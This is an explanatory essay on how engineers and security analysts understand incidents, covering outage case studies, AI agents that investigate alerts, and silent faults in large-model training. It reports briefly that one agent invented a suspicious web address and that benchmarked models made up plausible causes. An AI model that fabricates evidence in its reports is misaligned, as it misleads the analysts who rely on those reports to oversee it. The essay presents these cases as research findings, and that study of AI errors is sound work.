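Engineers who notice something strange usually look for clues before they form a theory. SNAFUcatchers found that responders first looked quickly across the whole system. They connect this with research on experienced decision makers, who often recognise a situation as a familiar type before they analyse it. They say John Allspaw's master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), which examines the rules of thumb that teams use to resolve internet outages, describes the same behaviour. They also cite Allspaw on how people under pressure give up a less important goal to protect a more important one, for example by turning off a feature to keep the rest of a site running.

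Once responders have some clues, they propose explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. Marisa Grayson traced this process in four incidents for *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* (2019), using the engineers' chat logs and conversations with people who knew the incidents. For each incident, she charted the explanations engineers proposed, the signs they noticed and the actions they took. She also marked a "line of commitment", the point at which engineers act on an explanation they may still be unsure of.

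One incident began before dawn, when a website, its search function and even its monitoring charts became slow:

| Time | Explanation | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Early on | Something is wrong with one group of servers | Engineers switched to a nearly identical group, then dropped the idea |
| About 30 minutes | A temporary data store called memcache is slowing everything else | Some engineers favoured this, while others suspected the network |
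| Later | The network is overloaded | A network engineer with access to better measurements confirmed it and ruled out memcache |
| About an hour | Backups are filling the link between two data centres | An engineer remembered a change to the backups, and the team decided to reverse it |

The team had made that change earlier in the week, but it did no harm until the weekly backup started. Grayson found that engineers gave priority to recent changes even when the evidence may have supported another explanation. This habit is sensible because it makes the search much shorter. If a company makes 300 updates a day, about 12 of them happened in the past hour and 2,100 in the past week. Reversing a recent change is also often quick. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, stopped an outage that February by reversing a change that was withdrawing customers' internet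 addresses, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of them. But the habit fails when a change causes no damage until days later.

In another of Grayson's incidents, a small share of requests disappeared. The usual logs contained no errors, because the requests never reached the servers that would have recorded them. Engineers first removed some machines they had recently added for testing, which didn't help. A network engineer then found an old load balancer rule that sent some requests to a machine that no longer existed. A newer rule had somehow reactivated the old one. Removing both rules stopped the errors, but the engineers never agreed on how one had affected the other.

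### How well the three levels fit

Endsley's levels describe the slow website incident well enough once the team had understood it. The engineers perceived slow responses in several places, comprehended that backups were filling the link, and could project that the site would stay slow while the backups ran. The levels fit less well during the hour before the team understood the problem.

For most of that hour the engineers had several possible explanations and were certain of none. A test such as SAGAT usually gives one mark for the right answer, but an engineer who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a network fault and a 40 per cent chance of a memcache fault understands her situation better than one who is certain it is memcache. A researcher could instead ask for probabilities and score them by the squared error, (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the true explanation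 and a lower score is better. If the fault is in the network, the first engineer scores 0.16 and the second scores 1.

Engineers also act to understand what a service is doing. Removing a rule from a load balancer, for example, is both an attempted repair and an experiment, although Endsley separates awareness from decisions and actions. A failed repair still helps because it rules out a possible cause. A repair can also succeed before anyone understands the fault, as it did with the missing requests.

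The chat logs record only the explanations that people chose to write down, so they omit any idea an engineer considered and rejected without mentioning it. Grayson's published article also works through only two of the four incidents in detail. It can show that engineers follow several explanations at once, but it can't establish whether teams that do so recover sooner.

### How often people have to step in

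Automation contributed to all these incidents, but a handful of cases can't show what part it usually plays. The VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, is a much larger source. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, began with more than 10,000 reports. A search for words such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing" reduced them to 459, and further review left 189. Nash then labelled these reports with six codes. The examples below are illustrations:

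| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection | An automatic test notices that customers are getting errors |
| Contributing factor | An update program installs a faulty version on every server |
| Hindering remediation | A tool keeps restoring the setting that engineers are trying to change |
| Involved in solution | A deployment tool puts the previous version back |
| Manual intervention | Engineers have to stop or correct something by hand |
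| Action item | The company plans new automation after the incident |

The same tool can have several of these roles in one incident. An update program might spread a fault, delay recovery by overwriting the repair, and then distribute the correct version.

People had to intervene in 75 per cent of the reported incidents involving automation. Companies seldom publish reports about faults that automation fixed by itself, so this figure doesn't show how often automation fails. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults and automation repairs 980 of them without anyone noticing. If the company reports the other 20 and people have to step in for 15, they intervene in 75 per cent of the reported incidents but only 1.5 per cent of all faults.

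These few faults are probably the hardest. Nash draws on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that fixing an automated system is likely to take more knowledge than running it normally. Automation that handles the 980 easier faults also takes away most of the engineers' chances to practise.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Engineers at Cloudflare had to diagnose a fault of this kind when much of the company's network began returning errors. The fault was in a file used by the bot detection system, a machine-learning model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a program. The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model considers.

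In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the trouble to a change in database permissions. The query that built the file didn't specify which database to use, and after the change it also returned rows from a second one. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that handled customers' traffic could accept at most 200. The enlarged file exceeded this limit, and the software failed while loading it.

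Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The permissions change was still spreading through the database machines, and only the machines that already had it produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering.

| Time (UTC) | What engineers saw or did | What they did not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | They made the permissions change | It would enlarge the file |
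| 11:28 | Errors appeared in customers' traffic | Servers were loading a bad file |
| 11:31 to 11:35 | An automatic test detected the problem, and engineers opened an incident call | |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | They investigated Workers KV, a data storage service with high traffic and many errors | Workers KV was failing because it depended on the software that loaded the file |
| 13:05 | They moved two services to an older version of that software, which reduced the damage | |
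| 13:37 | They were confident that the file had triggered the outage, and worked on restoring an earlier one | |
| 14:24 | They stopped the production of new files and saw the service recover with an old one | |
| 14:30 | They had distributed a good file, and most traffic was flowing again | |
| 17:06 | All services were working | |

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, for three reasons. The error had disappeared and returned, which Cloudflare considers very unusual for an internal error. The company's status page, where customers check for problems, had also gone down, although it ran on another company's systems. And Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic, had recently carried out a series of large attacks.

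Some invented probabilities illustrate why this suspicion was reasonable. Suppose an engineer first puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If repeated failure and recovery is three times as likely in an attack as in an internal fault, observing it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. If the status page is also ten times as likely to fail in an attack as in an internal fault, its failure raises the odds to 30 to 4, or 88 per cent.

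The last step depends heavily on the assumption that the status page is more likely to fail in one case than in the other. But an outage sends many customers to the page at once, which might overload it whatever the cause. If the page is equally likely to fail in both cases, its failure is no evidence for either, and the chance stays at 43 per cent. Cloudflare describes the failure as a coincidence and doesn't explain it further. An engineer in the same position could check how often the page has failed during ordinary outages.

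The changing file also made it hard to test explanations. Suppose half the database machines had the permissions change, and each query ran on a machine chosen at random. An engineer who tried a useless repair during a failure would still have an even chance of seeing the service recover with the next file. Five good files in a row would be unlikely by luck alone (0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent), but waiting for them would take about 25 minutes.

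Cloudflare doesn't say which observation led its engineers to the file. The errors may have become steady by then, because the network stopped recovering once every database machine had the change. Steady errors would have given the engineers one less reason to suspect an attack. The test at 14:24 was more convincing than any earlier recovery because the engineers had stopped the production of new files, so a good one could no longer arrive by chance.

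Engineers also had to deal with the effects of the outage and of its repair. Tools that automatically added debugging information to each error used so much processing power that they slowed the network, rather like the command recorder in the STELLA report. After engineers fixed the file, customers who had been unable to log in tried again, and the backlog overwhelmed the customer control panel. It took until about 15:30 to add enough capacity. Even an engineer who fully understood the original fault might not have predicted this.

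### False leads in 2026

During an outage at the social media company Bluesky in April 2026, engineers saw too many symptoms at once. A new internal program was sending requests of 15,000 to 20,000 items each, and every item opened its own network connection. Each connection needs a port number, and one address has at most 65,536, so four large simultaneous requests could have used them all. The failed connections produced many log messages, which used up memory until the operating system shut the service down.

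Hochstein quotes the Bluesky engineer Jim Calabro, who told users on the status page that an outside provider was responsible. Calabro had seen data being lost between a cloud provider and Bluesky's data centre. The loss was real but had not caused the outage. A large service always has some errors, so an engineer who looks for them will usually find some that are unrelated to the incident.

Calabro's team restored the service before finding the underlying cause. They knew that connections were running out but not what was using them, which was enough to choose a repair. Waiting for a full explanation would have prolonged the outage. They made the program choose from a large range of local addresses instead of always using the same one, which gave it many more combinations of address and port. Calabro called the repair "crazy, but effective", and the team removed it after fixing the real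 fault.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) examines Microsoft's account of an outage that cut off a group of data centres in the western United States run by Azure, its cloud service. Repair work had led to the withdrawal of the routes that other networks use to find Azure. The physical links and the connections between routers still appeared healthy, which at first hid the role of the repair work. Because outside networks couldn't reach the region, the problem looked like a routing fault between Azure and other companies.

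Each of the three outages called for a different check. Cloudflare's engineers needed to know whether two failures had the same cause. Calabro needed to know whether the missing data was unusual, and a record of losses on an ordinary day could have shown this. Azure's engineers needed a measurement from outside, such as a test request from another company's network, because their own instruments were measuring links that worked.

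### Reading a postmortem without hindsight

Anyone who reads about these outages afterward already knows which clue mattered. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer, commented that Cloudflare took an unusually long 2.5 hours to find the faulty file and wasted time looking for an attack, though it accepted that the suspicion was understandable. But the 2.5 hours matches the period from 11:05, when the permissions change went live, to 13:37. Customers saw no errors until 11:28, so the engineers had about two hours and nine minutes. Cloudflare also doesn't state how long the engineers considered an attack, or how many of them did, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the mistake delayed them.

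A chart of the file's size would have shown a clear jump that morning, but Cloudflare's engineers might still have missed it. If a company keeps 10,000 charts and 1 per cent of them look odd at any moment for harmless reasons, an engineer who didn't already know the answer would have to find the jump among about 100 other oddities. An automatic check that rejects oversized files would help more, because nobody has to notice anything. Cloudflare planned something similar, to check the files it generates as strictly as files from its users.

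Postmortems can encourage hindsight bias by leaving out the explanations that engineers rejected. SNAFUcatchers found that review meetings lasted about an hour and concentrated on technical details, with little attention to matters such as staffing or the pace of work. The versions that companies publish contain even less information. Hochstein, quoted in Elezea's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), argues that companies leave out details because critics can use them as evidence of poor engineering. Cloudflare's account is unusual in admitting that its engineers suspected the wrong cause, and critics promptly used that admission against the company.

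A review can reduce hindsight bias by recording what each person had seen and believed at the time. For example, an entry might read "12:10: status page down, two of us now think this is an attack", followed by what the team checked next. Chat logs preserve some of this automatically. Such a record would also help address Flach's objection to "lost awareness" as an explanation.

In his letter, Hochstein asks researchers for case studies that follow how engineers diagnose an incident and limit its damage. He argues that counting incidents and measuring their length discards the details engineers would learn most from. He also wants displays that help people move between many dashboards, better tools for working together, and evidence of when AI diagnosis tools can be trusted. He writes that these AI tools currently give responders one more uncertain signal to weigh.

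His request is reasonable, but researchers would need access to records that companies usually keep private. SNAFUcatchers say companies guard their postmortems much as they guard their program code. A participant at the New York meeting jokingly called the collection a "write-only memory", since few people read old postmortems even inside a company.

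## How does awareness change when AI agents investigate?

An AI agent is a language model that can call other programs, read what they return and choose what to look up next. Agents now do much of the searching and comparing that analysts and engineers used to do. For example, an agent can search thousands of old postmortems during an outage, though few engineers read them. This saves time, but people also came to understand an incident by searching, so someone who receives a finished explanation may understand less than someone who had to work it out.

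### What agents do and what they leave to people

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called the Companion that investigates alerts in the SOC of a large university. For a typical alert, it checks the reputation of the outside address, searches for the university machine that contacted it, and looks up the machine's owner. Each search depends on the result of the one before. An analyst who does this by hand spends most of the time copying values between browser tabs and little of it judging the alert.

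*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes several agents that Google uses in reliability engineering. One spends about two minutes collecting evidence before an alert reaches an engineer. Another, AI Operator, investigates the alert, chooses a repair and waits to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, AI Operator investigates again and looks for a different repair.

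| Step | What the agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Search logs, recent changes, ownership records and similar past incidents | Supply facts that no record contains |
| Propose a cause | Draft a verdict on an alert, or suggest what caused an outage | Accept, check or reject it |
| Repair | The Companion only recommends an action; AI Operator can carry one out | Approve repairs to critical services, and take over when the agent fails |
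| Write the report | Draft it in the team's usual format | Edit it, file it and answer for it |

Google grades its agents by how much they do without a person. At level 1 an agent investigates and a person does the rest. At level 2 it can also make repairs that a person has approved. At level 3 it can make repairs without approval in well-defined cases. At level 4 it would manage a whole unfamiliar incident. These levels of automation are unrelated to Endsley's levels of awareness. AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents.

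In the file-server case, a level 1 agent could show the analyst the login, the holiday and the transfer speed together at 2:01, and she would decide what to do. A level 3 agent might disconnect the server immediately. That would save nearly all the data, but the analyst would have to decide whether it was safe to reconnect the server after an incident she had not followed.

### Experiments on taking over from automation

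Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran the classic experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and then made it fail. People took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness fell most likely because people had switched from actively working with information to passively receiving it. An analyst who reads an agent's draft instead of searching the logs makes a similar switch.

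*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task with different divisions of work between person and computer. While the computer was working, performance improved most when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

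In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or took over a later stage. The four stages were collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if an outcome tends to rise with the degree of automation.

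| Outcome | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take over | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

Tau measures how consistent a trend is, so −0.29 doesn't mean awareness fell by 29 per cent. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. Google's agent is on the safer side because it gathers evidence without choosing actions. The Companion goes further by recommending actions, although it can't carry them out.

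Of the two warnings, the one about awareness has weaker evidence. The p-value was 0.049 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.10 on a two-sided test. Some of the experiments also inferred awareness from people's mistakes, so part of the measured fall in awareness may be a fall in performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found a significant effect. In their own study, licensed nuclear plant operators working in a full simulator had better awareness when procedures were more automated. They conclude that there is little evidence of the trade-off in complex work.

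This is a good reason not to apply the averages directly to a SOC. But three experiments without a significant effect don't show that professionals are unaffected, because the meta-analysis counts any non-significant difference as zero, and small studies often miss real effects. Unlike the automation in these experiments, language models can explain their conclusions in words. Reading an explanation might keep a person informed, if the explanation is true.

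### How often agents find the right cause

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tests agents on 754 faults of 57 types in two cloud applications. Each case is a saved copy of a broken system, which the agent inspects with ordinary diagnostic tools. The highest scores among eleven models were 78 per cent correct on one application and 68 per cent on the other. Newer models have come out since, so the best agents may now score higher.

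The benchmark also records the evidence an agent would need to confirm each cause. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of this evidence in 33 per cent of cases on one application and 29 per cent on the other. An engineer has no good way to tell such an answer from a wrong one. Moosmann and colleagues similarly found that human analysts were often right about an alert without knowing why.

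A written explanation can be wrong and still score well. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models that had to infer causes from incident reports often left out technical details or made up plausible causes. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer had caused file uploads to fail. The model's answer correctly identified the upload failure but attributed it to a general fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The answer scored well because the scoring methods counted words and phrases it shared with the correct answer.

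A made-up pair of sentences shows how this happens:

- Users could not upload files because of a routing change.
- Users could not upload files because of a database fault.

Eight of the ten words match, but an engineer who believed the second sentence would repair the wrong system first. Most of the matching words describe the symptom, which she already knew.

Exams can overstate models' abilities in another way. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier tests. In one, GPT-4o correctly answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions about security, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. In the other, models had to sort reports, research a threat and write an assessment, as analysts do. None described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept.

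Giving agents more freedom seems to help them diagnose faults. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that language models in simple software frameworks diagnose faults better than agents with hand-crafted designs. But this freedom could make the agents' work harder to follow, because an engineer can check a familiar procedure step by step but may not know what to expect from an agent that chooses its own steps.

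### The Companion in daily use

Banstola and colleagues' fieldwork lasted about 14 months. Two doctoral students worked shifts as tier 1 analysts, built the Companion around the work they saw, and offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. Six analysts used it on the 108 tickets in the study, which they chose themselves. (A ticket is the record of one alert and its investigation.)

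At first, the Companion handled only three tickets in more than four weeks, partly because analysts didn't trust search results that a language model had typed out. The researchers then had the Companion attach a screenshot of the page behind each search. The model could produce only text, so it could not have invented the screenshots. In the last four weeks, the Companion handled 48 per cent of the SOC's tickets.

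Analysts reused at least some of the Companion's text on 91 per cent of the 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67 per cent. The published counts make it possible to work out how the verdicts compared:

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed it as harmless | Analyst closed it as uncertain | Analyst closed it as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
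| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts often knew something the Companion could not look up. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as harmless, 15 came from one rule about tunnels, which let people reach a program on a private machine from the internet. Students at this university often set up tunnels on their own devices. One of the seven outright disagreements was a clear mistake by the Companion. The alert mentioned malware only as background, but the Companion treated it as if it were on the machine. Banstola and colleagues thought the other six could have been judged either way.

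Banstola and colleagues also found one fabricated detail, a suspicious web address that the Companion listed even though it appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. The researchers take such checks as a sign that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly.

The first row of the table is less reassuring, because analysts agreed with all 38 harmless verdicts. When they changed other verdicts, they nearly always made the alert less serious. They may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless. But analysts most need to catch real attacks that the Companion calls harmless, and the study can't show whether they would. Nobody outside the SOC reinvestigated the tickets to check the verdicts.

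The study measured use and time but did not test what analysts understood. Half the final reports were at least 96.7 per cent similar to the Companion's draft. An analyst could produce such a report after checking every line of the draft or without reading it at all. On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the Companion no message after their first request, either because its evidence was clear or because they didn't look closely, though the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

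Three analysts handled 100 of the tickets:

| Analyst | Median time with the Companion | Own estimate of time without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for something new |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The estimated times with the Companion include interruptions, so it may save more time than they suggest. But the estimates come from interviews, and analysts may have given the Companion their easier tickets. A2 said the saved time allowed deeper analysis, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Both statements could be true, and the second is a reason to find out how well A2 would manage if the Companion failed.

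A short test could directly measure whether an analyst understands a ticket less well when the Companion handles it. When she closes a ticket, the software could occasionally hide the draft and ask which machine was involved, why the activity was harmless and what would have changed the verdict. Her answers could then be compared with those for tickets she investigated by hand. The comparison would be more reliable if the Companion's tickets were chosen at random.

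### What analysts asked a chatbot

A chatbot leaves more of the investigation to the analyst than an agent does. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Most were requests to explain a command or other technical record, or to help with wording. Conversations usually lasted one to three turns. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves.

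CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, likewise says that analysts preferred evidence and context to recommendations. This may be partly because the tool they used, GPT-4, had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but didn't have enough information about a customer's network to recommend whether to disconnect a server.

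Singh and colleagues studied what analysts asked, and did not set out to evaluate the answers or test what analysts learned from them. An analyst who asks what a command does may recognise it next time or ask again. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data, which could show whether the same analysts keep asking the same questions.

Singh and colleagues' data also came from a single company. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from several organisations, all of whom had used language models. Interviews can show what people think of these tools, but not whether the tools help them understand an incident.

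### Google's gains and safeguards

Google has stronger evidence that AI saves time. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-generated suggestion of the likely cause reduced the average time to limit an incident's damage by 10 per cent. Dashboards that assemble evidence for each incident reduced it by about 44 per cent in the incidents they supported, but this figure is harder to interpret because those incidents may have been easier to diagnose. Neither figure measures how well engineers understood the incidents.

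The safeguards are sensible because many of them work even if nobody understands what the agent is doing. AI Operator can't change a service directly. It sends its plan to a separate control program, which does a dry run and checks that no conflicting repair is under way. If the risk looks high, the program requests an engineer's approval. Engineers can also pause every agent at once with a "red button".

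These last two safeguards depend on people at difficult moments. The request for approval arrives when something is unusual, and it goes to an engineer who may not have followed the incident. AI Operator publishes its reasoning and hands over its findings when it gives up, so she doesn't have to start from nothing, but she still has to judge whether the findings are right.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve engineers' manual skills when manual intervention can't keep up with the work. They want engineers to set the agents' limits and judge their performance. They have a point about scale, since Google expects AI to help it produce four times as much code, and no team could practise repairing all of it by hand. But engineers who never repair anything will struggle to set good limits or recognise a bad repair. Regular practice on recorded incidents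 would preserve some of the skill without slowing real repairs.

Google's method for evaluating its agents has a related weakness. After an incident, software suggests which repair worked, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Her answer becomes part of the standard Google tests its agents against. If she is tired and accepts a wrong suggestion, an agent that later makes the same mistake will look correct.

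### Who should write the report?

Hochstein (2026) argues in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* that AI poses the greatest danger after the incident, when teams write the report. He welcomes help with gathering data, which is slow and tedious, but says that people discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain an incident in their own words. If a model writes the report, nobody has to check whether the explanation fits the evidence. The report may describe nonexistent connections between systems and miss real ones, yet seem convincing to a reader who wasn't there.

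He considers this more dangerous than using AI to write code or diagnose an outage, because code can fail a test and a bad diagnosis won't fix the service, whereas a bad report has no immediate consequences. The difference is smaller for diagnosis than he suggests, because a service can recover before anyone has found the cause. Bluesky's engineers restored theirs before they knew what was using up its connections. An agent could restart a server, see the alert clear and record the wrong cause, which would mislead whoever read the report.

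The limited evidence on machine-written summaries supports Hochstein's distinction between helping and replacing the writer. *Integrating large language models into security incident response* studied 18 Google security analysts and 50 real incidents. Banstola and colleagues report that summaries written by the model alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while working with the model could save analysts effort and make summaries more readable and consistent. A readable summary doesn't show that its writer learned anything, so Hochstein's main claim remains untested. A company could test it by having some engineers write reports themselves and others edit a model's draft, then asking both groups a month later how the system had failed.

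In another post, Hochstein doubts that AI tools will help much with the hardest outages, which come from unexpected interactions between components. Each engineer understands only part of the system, so responders have to combine what they know to understand the whole. He argues that if the best people struggle with this, AI will too. This doesn't follow, because people struggle partly for lack of time to read about every component, and an agent can read much faster. His argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody has written down, which an agent can get only by asking.

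### Does human review catch an agent's mistakes?

Most of these systems rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of AI in investigations, mainly those using public information, and recommend that models collect and sort material while analysts verify it, write the reports and support decisions. But they found that researchers have concentrated on collection and analysis and largely neglected the steps this plan would leave to analysts. Few of the studies had human analysts evaluate the systems. More than twenty raised invented facts as a concern, but the rate of invention had been measured for only one system for investigating public information, at 4 per cent under favourable conditions. Ndichu and colleagues found a similar shortage of evaluation in research on screening alerts, where only a small part of their 87 main studies tested a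 system in real operations.

Review may also get worse as agents improve, because people miss a larger share of rare signals. Some invented numbers show what this could mean for every 100 tickets:

| | Agent's mistakes | Share the analyst catches | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Better agent | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Better agent after a log source fails | 10 | 50% | 5 |

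The better agent halves the remaining mistakes on an ordinary day, even though the analyst has become less watchful. But if the agent suddenly loses some of its evidence, more mistakes get through than with the weaker agent. Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off between routine work and recovery.

A SOC could measure how well its analysts catch mistakes by giving them old tickets with errors planted in the drafts, including real attacks labeled harmless. If analysts caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 per cent. The SOC should mix the flawed drafts with many correct ones, because analysts who expect a mistake in every ticket will look harder than they do on an ordinary shift.

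## What can automated machine-learning infrastructure hide from its operators?

A SOC that plants errors in an agent's drafts knows which drafts are wrong. Engineers training a large AI model seldom have a correct answer to check against, because nobody knows in advance what the finished model's numbers should be. Their software also repairs most faults before anyone looks. A training run can therefore look normal for weeks while some of its calculations are wrong.

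### How a training run works

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Thousands of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, share the work. In each step, groups of chips process different pieces of text and calculate how the parameters should change. They combine their results, update the parameters and begin the next step together. Engineers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, which should fall as training goes on.

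Because the chips wait for one another, one broken chip can stop them all. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to continue. If a chip fails 20 minutes after the last checkpoint, monitoring software detects the failure, swaps in a spare machine, loads the checkpoint and repeats the lost 20 minutes. An engineer may see only a short gap in a chart the next morning.

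### How much automation repairs

Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. They may have done many smaller jobs, but automation clearly handled most restarts.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted about 55,000 incidents in three months of training at the Chinese company behind TikTok:

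| Type of incident | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 72% | A program stops with an error message |
| Implicit failure | 11% | The job hangs or slows down, and no message explains why |
| Manual restart | 17% | Engineers stop the job to change its code or data |

Explicit failures typically took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

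ByteDance's system saves time by removing suspect machines before anyone knows which ones are faulty. It may remove a group of eight when only one or two are faulty. In one case it removed six machines and restarted the job, and several days of testing then showed that two of them had defective processing cores. This makes sense when nearly 10,000 GPUs would otherwise sit idle, but it means a run can recover long before anyone understands what went wrong.

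Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes. If each restart takes 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes are useful. So they divided the cluster into groups that can restart separately while the others continue. Google's training similarly continues with fewer chips after a local failure, losing tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

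| Training run | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 GPUs | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, whole cluster restarts | About 100,000 GPUs | 44% |
| Meta, groups restart separately | About 100,000 GPUs | 80% |

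The last column measures whether the chips were working, but not whether their results were right. If a defective chip corrupts eight hours of training before anyone notices, those hours still look productive at the time. A job that runs 10 per cent slower than it should can still score 97 per cent.

Automatic restarts work less well when the cause of the failure remains. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a cluster of 504 GPUs in South Korea, where software retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes. Four of 12 series of retries resumed training, compared with 13 of 104 sessions that people started by hand. Lablup presents this as 33 against 12.5 per cent, but a series contains several attempts. The 12 series included 61 retries, so if each successful series reached training once, about 7 per cent of retries worked.

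One job failed 30 times in a row after more than 25 hours of successful training. In another case, nobody had renewed the software licences after a hardware replacement, so the machines could not join the cluster and the retries failed for hours. An operator who sees that recovery is "in progress" could easily assume that the software is dealing with the problem. A count of identical failures in a row would be more useful to her than that status message.

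### Four faults that ordinary charts can miss

A stopped job is at least easy to notice. Some faults let the job continue:

| Fault | What a dashboard shows | What is true | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | Chips are busy and the loss is falling | A defective chip is giving wrong results | Repeating the same calculation on another machine |
| Slow machines | Every chip is working at a steady speed | Most chips keep waiting for a few | Measuring which chips arrive last at each exchange |
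| Numerical errors | No chip reports a fault | Healthy chips are rounding badly or using a wrong formula | Comparing results with a slower, more precise calculation |
| Faulty data loading | Data arrive on time | The model sees repeated, missing or wrongly labelled examples | Inspecting the data just before they enter the model |

### Silent data corruption

In *Gemini* (2023), its first report on its Gemini models, Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detector that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 1.9 million. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have just over one incident a day. Other chips may fail at a different rate, and the detector may have missed some incidents.

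Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this corruption in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on these and on healthy machines. They made the calculations exactly repeatable, so any difference in the results had to come from the hardware.

The models trained from scratch had practically identical loss curves, but their parameters drifted apart. One machine calculated correctly for about 450 steps before its model began to drift. An engineer who saw only the loss curves would have had no reason to suspect any of the machines.

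The drift was often harmless. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further for particular tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. One model, however, scored zero on a question-answering test on which the healthy machine's model scored 91 per cent, because its loss had jumped near the end of training. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training, and their models recovered. The experiments used one machine at a time and fairly small models, so they can't show how often corruption would ruin a large run.

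In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that corruption can resemble harmless noise or permanently push the model's parameters off course. Repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Finding the defective machine is hard because the chips combine their results at every step, which spreads one chip's error to all of them. Testing every machine can also miss it. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic program caught only 70 per cent of these defects. If an engineer thinks a machine has a 50 per cent chance of being defective, and healthy machines always pass the test, then a machine that passes still has a 23 per cent chance of being defective (0.15 / 0.65).

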